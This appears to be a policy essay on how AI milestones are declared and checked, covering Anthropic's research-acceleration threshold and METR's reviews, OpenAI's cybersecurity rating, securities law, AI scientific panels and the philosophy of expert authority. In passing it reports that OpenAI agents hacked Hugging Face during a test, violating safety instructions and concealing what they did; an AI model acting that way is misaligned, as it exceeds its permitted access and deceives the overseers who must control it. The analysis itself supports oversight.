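The doubling has to beat two baselines. Let $r$ be the new pace, $r_e$ the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and $r_f$ the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The first condition is then

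$$r \ge 2 \times \max(r_e,\, r_f)$$

If the expected pace is 10 points a year on some scale of ability and the fastest sustained pace was 12, progress has to reach 24 points a year rather than 20. A company that has had a faster period can't meet the test just by recovering from a slow one.

Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, and progress in AI multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in succession would give

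$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so a company moving at double pace would make an 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity.

### What the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Instead, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It will also report its progress, subject to review by at least one disinterested outsider. The security projects were under way before anyone declared the threshold met, as Anthropic had announced in April that they had begun.

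The same policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even hostile states couldn't steal its models and that its own chief executive couldn't misuse them. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and has promised to do so only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

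Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the strict measures will depend on an agreement that may never come. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic author wrote in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, even if outsiders had come to think of them as binding.

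The milder duties make it easier for a company to admit that it has reached a threshold. A company that had to halt training at that point would have a very strong reason to find that it hadn't reached it. But a declaration changes less if the company then only has to improve its monitoring and write reports.

### Two risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic explains in periodic risk reports whether it thinks its models have reached such thresholds. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff. In a May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR agreed because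 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

METR also noted that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. By the autumn this had become the central issue.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products.

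Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, but it was less definite in the private version that METR read. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 "plausible".

From one leading indicator in the private report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. A company moving at that pace falls short of the threshold by 0.03 years of normal progress each year, which is about 11 days. In Anthropic's own example, the gain over a year would be

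$$9^{1.97} \approx 76$$

instead of 81. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, as the wide margin of error in METR's later estimate shows.

Readers of the public report could easily have assumed that the threshold was comfortably far away. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A statement about a threshold should include the uncertainty when that is much larger than the distance to the threshold.

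In its November review of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic had argued that factors other than AI caused the speed-up of 2025, though it believed AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. The threshold's second condition depends on that judgement about causes, so people could accept the figure of 1.97 and still disagree about how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

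METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for this one, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic changed its public position over the following weeks, mostly in documents for investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to start the process of selling shares to the public, and amended it twice in the next 15 days.

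| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | The speed-up is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
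| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's sentence of 2 November, which the company based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It based the sentence of 10 November on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. People could learn that a leading developer had crossed one of its main safety thresholds only by reading a share prospectus or someone else's account of one.

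Outside estimates had been rising too. Mowshowitz traces Anthropic's estimated speed-up from at least 1.5 in a late-September system card to about 1.7 in a later one, then to METR's 1.9 on 5 November. The next day, Cotra read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days after Cotra, but it relied on its expectations, whereas she relied on acceleration that METR had measured. The policy allows either, and there is a good argument for allowing expectations. Benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research that produced it is finished, so duties that began only then would come too late for the models they were meant to govern.

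But the condition is vague about what counts as expecting, because it sets no probability and no limit on how far ahead the company may look. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge by early 2027, which would be hard to believe without also expecting AI to speed up AI research before then. It could have declared the threshold met as soon as it adopted the test if it read the condition loosely, or it might still be waiting if it read it strictly. The date was therefore largely up to Anthropic, and readers can't check its decision because the filing doesn't identify the future models and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

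Anthropic had reasons to declare the milestone early as well as reasons to delay. By November it had signed commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and investors would be more willing to finance that spending if they believed AI was speeding up the company's research. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if it could only have hurt the company. It may still be right, and METR's measurements also suggest that it is.

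The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

### OpenAI's critical rating

OpenAI had faced a similar decision about computer security. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, which had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's tests had found significant progress in programming and computer security.

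The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI was then supposed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

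This consequence is much more severe than Anthropic's, and OpenAI carried out at least part of it by pausing some of the work. The framework required a halt, but OpenAI may have revised it by then or had safeguards ready for the rest of the work. The pause also seems to have been short, since a model called GPT-6 Astra was setting records in mathematics in September.

When a company announces a rating that delays its own product, the announcement is more credible than a sales claim because it goes against the company's short-term interest. But it also advertises what the product can do. By August, OpenAI could hardly have played down its models' hacking ability, because one of its AI agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according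 to X-Risk Daily.

All the checks in this case are inside the company. OpenAI employs the people who run the tests and those who review them, and it can reassign them or close their team. An outside evaluator could at least report that a rating had changed without good reason. An outsider would also help when a company rates a model lower than the evidence supports and so has nothing to announce.

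### What securities law adds

Investors can sue over a share prospectus, unlike a safety policy. The US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering claim damages if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question what executives tell them.

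Suppose an investor pays $100 a share and the price drops to $70 after the truth comes out. She can claim up to $30 a share, less any part of the drop that the company proves had another cause.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 normally protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A company is protected if it identified its statement as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations instead of hiding them for fear of being sued.

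**The protection does not cover initial public offerings.** Congress explicitly excluded them, along with companies that don't yet file regular public reports. Anthropic therefore can't use it for the forecasts in its first prospectus, though it could for many forecasts it made after listing. However, an older Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule protects forecasts in registration statements, including those for first offerings, if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Courts also take clear and specific warnings into account.

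Two court rulings bear on the wording Anthropic used. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Writing "we expect" therefore doesn't protect a company that leaves out serious evidence against the expectation. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders *could* misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, already had. A company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has come true may be misleading its investors.

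Anthropic's amendments fit that rule closely. The company first warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration, then admitted a week later that this had already happened. It changed "may imminently meet" to "have met". These changes gave investors a plainer statement than readers of the August risk report had received. Investors can sue under the 1933 Act over the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so the company and its banks had a strong reason to correct the drafts before then. Legal caution may explain the changes, but new evidence could too, since METR published its assessment between the two amendments.

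Prospectuses are otherwise a poor source of information. A company risks little by warning of too much, so it lists every risk its lawyers can think of, and saying that something "may" happen is weak evidence that it will. A statement that the company "made a determination" is stronger evidence, because it describes an event that either took place or didn't. But nobody verifies these statements in advance. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

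The law also protects only a limited group. If Anthropic's research speeds up more than it predicted and its shares rise, its investors have no loss to claim for, even if the acceleration has endangered everyone else. Executives also face a looser standard when they speak outside a public offering. Investors who sue for fraud must usually show that the speaker lied or was reckless, and courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as ordinary salesmanship. They would probably treat Altman's remark that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" the same way.

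In each of these arrangements the company that built the technology also makes the declaration, and what varies is who can contradict it.

| Case | Definition | Who declares | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 to April 2026 | A term in an unpublished contract, reported in 2024 as the ability to make about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | An independent expert panel, which never ruled | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and Microsoft loses exclusive rights |
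| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Double the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, who can criticise but not overrule | More security, monitoring and reporting, but no pause |
| Anthropic's share prospectus | Anything important to a reasonable investor | Anthropic | Directors and banks beforehand, and courts if investors sue | Damages for investors who lost money |
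| OpenAI's critical cybersecurity rating | In the 2025 version, the ability to attack well-defended systems without human help | OpenAI's leaders | An internal advisory group and a board committee | A halt to development until safeguards are specified; in August 2026, a partial pause |

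## How official scientific panels reach a judgement

Governments that don't want to rely on a company's declaration can consult scientists they choose themselves. Since 2023, governments have set up panels that review other people's research and institutes that test AI models directly. These bodies advise governments on how fast AI is improving and how dangerous it is, but none has the job that the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had, of announcing that AGI or superintelligence has arrived.

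### Two international panels

World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a shared account of the science. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, which became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who comment on the drafts. Civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also comment. The writers have full discretion over the text, so a government can't remove a sentence it dislikes.

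The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years, as Minkara notes. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs. UN officials support the panel but don't review or approve its findings. The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. This is a serious gap because military advantage is one reason a government might want superintelligence.

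Neither panel can demand evidence from a company, and no government has to act on what they find. The UN panel presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that can't make rules either.

The two panels are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the international report, also sit on the UN panel. The UN panel's first report repeatedly cites the international one. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be. Bengio was also one of the four people the European Commission named as support for von der Leyen's forecast, so neither panel is a fully independent check on it.

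### What they have written about the pace of AI

Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI starts to speed up AI research. These possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and the summary doesn't say how likely each one is, so a minister would learn only that she can't rule any of them out.

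The UN panel was more definite in its first report, in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It cited Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. It also cited METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. Over a year, the change in doubling time means

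$$2^{12/6.6} \approx 3.5 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 2^{12/4.6} \approx 6.1$$

so the length of task that AI could complete was growing about sixfold a year instead of three-and-a-half-fold.

The panel mentioned superintelligence in passing, as one of the things people now mean by "AI". The closest it came to a forecast was a list of possible developments, which put "self-organizing and self-improving agents" in the long term without giving a year. That placement already looks complacent, because in November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though this is still some way from agents that improve themselves without help.

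### The EU panel's alerts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel with more power. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers, and in 2025 it advertised for 60. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the Act's category of "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

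An alert can lead to severe consequences, in several steps:

1. The panel explains its reasons and identifies the developer.
2. The Commission informs a board of national representatives, and may then demand documents or test the model.
3. If it finds a serious risk, it may require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. A developer that refuses may have to pay up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

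The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf, but the Commission decides at every step whether to go on.

This is the nearest public equivalent to the company declarations described earlier. Scientists who didn't build a model can start a process that gives it a legal classification and its developer extra duties. The classification is little evidence of superintelligence, though, because models far below that level already qualify for it.

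### The government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Their staff test models, sometimes before release. Both began with voluntary agreements, so they could examine only what the companies offered. Their findings have no automatic legal effect, but they can influence ministers and the model's developer.

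In 2026 the US government began to intervene more directly. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. In June the Department of Commerce had used export-control law to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, who object that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion. By August the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier AI but was not releasing it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge whether the government applies its own standard consistently.

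The bodies also differ in their working rules:

| | International report | UN panel | EU panel | British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Lists contributors' affiliations | Members must disclose their interests | Each expert's declaration is public | Rules for government employees |
| Disagreement | Described in the text | Described in the text, under a "broad consensus" | Alerts need reasons, but the Act requires no record of dissent | The institute publishes one view |
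| Timing | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs | Alerts at any time | No fixed schedule |

### What the climate panel does differently

The best-known model for an official scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. The 2021 report received 78,007 comments, and the IPCC publishes them with the authors' replies.

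The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. The panel separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The International AI Safety Report uses "plausible" without a fixed meaning, so readers could take it to mean 5% or 50%.

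Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line, with the authors present to make sure it still matches the science. This gives governments a chance to remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they deleted one summary's figures on emissions by countries' income group, though the full report kept the data. But a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the summary later.

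The UN's AI panel has no such procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Keeping governments out protects the science, but it leaves every government free to treat the report as someone else's opinion.

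An AI panel could copy the IPCC's way of choosing authors or approving summaries without waiting for more research. Calibrated language is harder to copy because it needs a large open literature. Dozens of climate modelling groups run the same experiments and publish the results, so IPCC authors can see how much the results differ. A panel judging how much AI speeds up AI research would have little evidence beyond METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic.

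In the IPCC's terms, this is "limited evidence". A panel could hardly express high confidence in METR's estimate, even if it were exactly right, so a minister who read only the high-confidence findings would miss one of the most urgent ones. Review would also be weaker. IPCC authors must make unpublished sources available to reviewers, but an AI panel can't share evidence that companies never gave it.

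### Yearly reports and monthly change

IPCC assessments take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is tolerable for temperatures, which rise by about 0.2°C a decade, so a seven-year-old figure is about 0.14°C too low. AI moves much faster. If an ability doubles every $d$ months, a figure that is $a$ months old is too low by a factor of

$$2^{a/d}$$

According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the report's benchmark data run to May 2026 and the next yearly report is due in May 2027. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.6 months, it will by then be about six times the figure in the current report. Publishing every six months would limit the gap to a factor of 2.5, and publishing quarterly would limit it to 1.6.

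Part of the international report is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR estimated that agents could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about three hours.

The panels' defenders can reply that the panels publish more than once a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued the second interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025. The UN panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A University of Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had proposed twice-yearly reports from each working group, with special reports on urgent topics.

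Faster publication leaves less time for checking. The panel labelled its September brief an "advance unedited version", and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports.

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND argued that if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s, even yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. They recommended monitoring that works more like quantitative finance, with analysts following several indicators in real time. These could include time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Governments would also decide in advance what evidence should make them reconsider their plans. The paper's examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half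 of AI research.

Having a small office update a time horizon every week is better than asking a panel to write faster, because the panel can then take longer to work out what the number means. But the figures on automated research would have to come from the companies. Sarma and colleagues expect a single laboratory to be reluctant to share its figures while its rivals keep theirs private, and suggest that the industry or governments arrange for all laboratories to report together.

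### Consensus and the worst cases

A panel that has to agree on a text may leave out whatever its members can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because it thought the science too uncertain. Readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2021 the IPCC handled the problem better by giving a likely range and adding that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out.

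The AI panels do mention extreme outcomes. The first International AI Safety Report said of loss of control that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and that others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The UN panel's September brief said that some experts think human extinction is plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

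Such sentences leave out how many experts hold each view. Suppose 36 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and four put it at 50%. The average is

$$\frac{36 \times 1\% + 4 \times 50\%}{40} = 5.9\%$$

If the members split evenly instead, the average is 25.5%. The sentence "Some experts consider it plausible, others highly unlikely" describes both panels. A panel could make the difference clear by publishing its members' estimates anonymously, as surveys of forecasters already do. The estimates would not be reliable probabilities, but readers would know whether the worried members were a small minority or half the panel.

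Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, call the consensus in the UN panel's July report "smoothed". They want the panel to explain how it treats minority views and to use calibrated language. They also think the report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to harm from existing systems. Critics can therefore accuse the same panel of both hiding and promoting extreme views. Publishing the spread of opinion would help with both complaints.

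Some of the same critics object more strongly to the September brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the AI system for a company's failure to secure its tests. This is not quite fair, because the panel wrote in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". But it called the agents' behaviour the graver concern, since they had violated safety instructions and concealed what they did. Both points can be true, because poor security doesn't explain why the agents tried to exploit it.

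The critics have a stronger case when they ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. The choice of topic affects what governments worry about, and Tucker and colleagues had already asked the panel in July to explain how it sets priorities.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that structured disagreement matters more than consensus. They want experts to identify whether they differ about facts, theoretical models (as in the dispute over scaling) or values (as in a dispute over how much risk to accept).

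### Company employees and company data

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments can have conflicts of interest too. Ukraine raised a concern about an expert nominated by Russia, as dig.watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The panel's money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions for this funding in the July report, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They say this isn't evidence of undue influence, but they want the panel to publish the declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a stake.

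A panel without anyone from industry would lose people who know how the newest models work. The IPCC accepts industry scientists. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of a chapter in its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. He was one of many authors, and anyone who suspected bias could check the chapter against published research. Four company employees on a panel of 40 can't outvote the other members, though they could have more influence on technical points that the others can't check.

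Dependence on company data is a bigger problem. The UN panel wrote that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research, the same evidence that forty professors with no ties to industry would have had.

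Some independent checks don't need the companies' cooperation. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to test the influential models used to forecast AI progress, as economists and climate scientists test theirs. The testers would challenge a model's main assumptions, measure how much its results change under different ones, and compare old predictions with what happened. Under RAND's proposal, universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships would share the work, so that it didn't depend on one institution. Much of the material is already public, including the AI Futures Project's forecasts and its own grading of them.

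Of the three panels, only the EU's has a legal way to access a company's private evidence, and the Commission has to agree to each request.

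## Why knowing more does not settle who should decide

Even if a scientific panel could see every company's private evidence and its members agreed on a forecast, somebody would still have to choose what to do about it. The panel would have epistemic authority, meaning others would have good reason to believe what it says. Making that choice requires decision authority, the right to make choices that bind other people. For example, a seismologist can tell a mayor how likely an earthquake is, but only the mayor can order an evacuation.

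### The case for rule by the best informed

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) argues against the idea, defended by philosophers since Plato, that the people who know most should rule. Estlund concedes the idea's obvious appeal, asking "what could be stupider than holding a vote?" in life-and-death medical decisions.

Applied to superintelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. A bad decision could do enormous harm, so it matters a great deal that the decision is a good one.
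2. Few people understand the most capable AI models, and many of them work for frontier developers.
3. People who understand a subject make better decisions about it.
4. Therefore those researchers, or a body of similar experts, should decide whether and when to build superintelligence.

The third step is the weakest. An AI researcher may know much better than a voter how likely a model is to escape human control, but she has no special knowledge of how much risk a farmer in Kenya should bear for a better chance of curing his daughter's illness. A defender of the argument could reply that experts might also study other people's values, or have better moral judgement than most. Estlund's objection is meant to work even if that is true.

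### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he writes. He calls the mistake of treating expertise as a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. Medical practice supports him, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon correctly believes that the operation would save the patient.

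Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that knowledge can't be enough, because if knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone else. He proposes that a claim to authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes views that are "crazy or vicious", such as the belief that one race should rule the others.

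Estlund defended this position against the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgement, even after researchers have allowed for race, class, gender and religion. His argument required only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a trait, and he didn't claim that one exists.

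Such a suspicion is easy to justify with AI, because many company researchers have money at stake and were enthusiastic about the technology to begin with. Under Estlund's test, their knowledge gives them no right to decide, even if they are correct. The same applies to scientists who want to prohibit superintelligence. If they are right that it would kill everyone, a legislature has an excellent reason to ban it, but the scientists have no right to impose the ban themselves.

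Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, so a majority needs a justification too.

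His justification in the book starts from the idea that fairness isn't enough. A coin flip treats everyone equally, since no one can influence the result, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must respect a verdict even when the jury got it wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make juries fairly good at finding the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason. In his view, democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that reasonable people could accept, though other procedures may be more accurate.

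Superintelligence makes this defence of democracy harder. Estlund says that citizens should, within limits, obey mistaken laws, but his example is an unfair tax, which voters can later repeal. A mistake about superintelligence could be permanent, so the accuracy of the procedure matters much more, which strengthens Caplan's case. Democracy also works country by country, but an American decision to build superintelligence would affect billions of people who can't vote in American elections.

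Companies could answer that they don't claim to be anybody's boss. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and a company doesn't command anyone by training a model. It builds because the law allows it to. This is a good reply to the charge that companies commit the expert/boss fallacy, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they expose other people to a risk those people never accepted. We let drivers impose risks on others too, but legislatures set the speed limit. An excellent driver doesn't get to set his own limit, even if he is right that he could safely go faster.

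### How much evidence is enough

So far the argument rests on the assumption that experts can establish the facts without making value judgements. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. No evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

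Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term that Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* credits to Carl Hempel. Rudner's most striking example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wondered how sure its scientists had needed to be that a test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even asked. They had at least considered a similar danger from the hydrogen bomb. According to Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989), Edward Teller's first rough equations suggested that such a bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations in 1942 suggested that it would not.

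The statement "superintelligence is near" involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance within five years. An education ministry revising its school syllabus could reasonably conclude that superintelligence is not near, while a safety agency that needs five years to train inspectors could reasonably conclude that it is. A scientist who tells both of them that it is near, or that it isn't, is deciding for them which mistake to risk.

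Douglas accepts Hempel's point that values can't count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. An executive's wish to raise money, for example, is no reason to think that superintelligence is coming sooner. Values affect only how much evidence a person should demand before relying on a hypothesis.

### Just report the probability

The obvious solution is for the scientist to report a probability, such as 10%, and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch contains no live virus might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will then give one of them the wrong advice. If she reports the probability instead, each can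 decide according to what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is 10% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 10%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view had serious, possibly fatal, difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis.

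Douglas answers Jeffrey better by arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, decide how to classify unclear data and interpret the results. Her example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers set a strict standard for statistical significance, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers, and a looser standard does the opposite. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once.

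AI evaluators face similar choices. For example, a model might attempt 100 dangerous tasks, clearly succeed at 40, clearly fail at 40, and complete the other 20 only after somebody restarts it. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluators count the restarted attempts as successes and 40% if they count them as failures. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards above 50%, this choice determines whether the safeguards apply. A policymaker who sees only the final percentage can't tell that the evaluators made a choice.

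The evaluators should publish both figures. That would achieve much of what Jeffrey wanted, but a real study involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report every combination. Advisers also have to put their findings into a form that a minister can use. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that Rudner's original argument had flaws but concludes that scientific advisers still can't avoid value judgements in practice.

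Philosophers still disagree about whether scientists can avoid value judgements. Brian MacGillivray has defended value-free risk assessment, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Forecasters of superintelligence should follow Jeffrey as far as possible, giving probabilities instead of verdicts and saying which of their choices affected the number most. Rudner thought that scientists became more objective by being precise about their value judgements.

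### One forecast, two decisions

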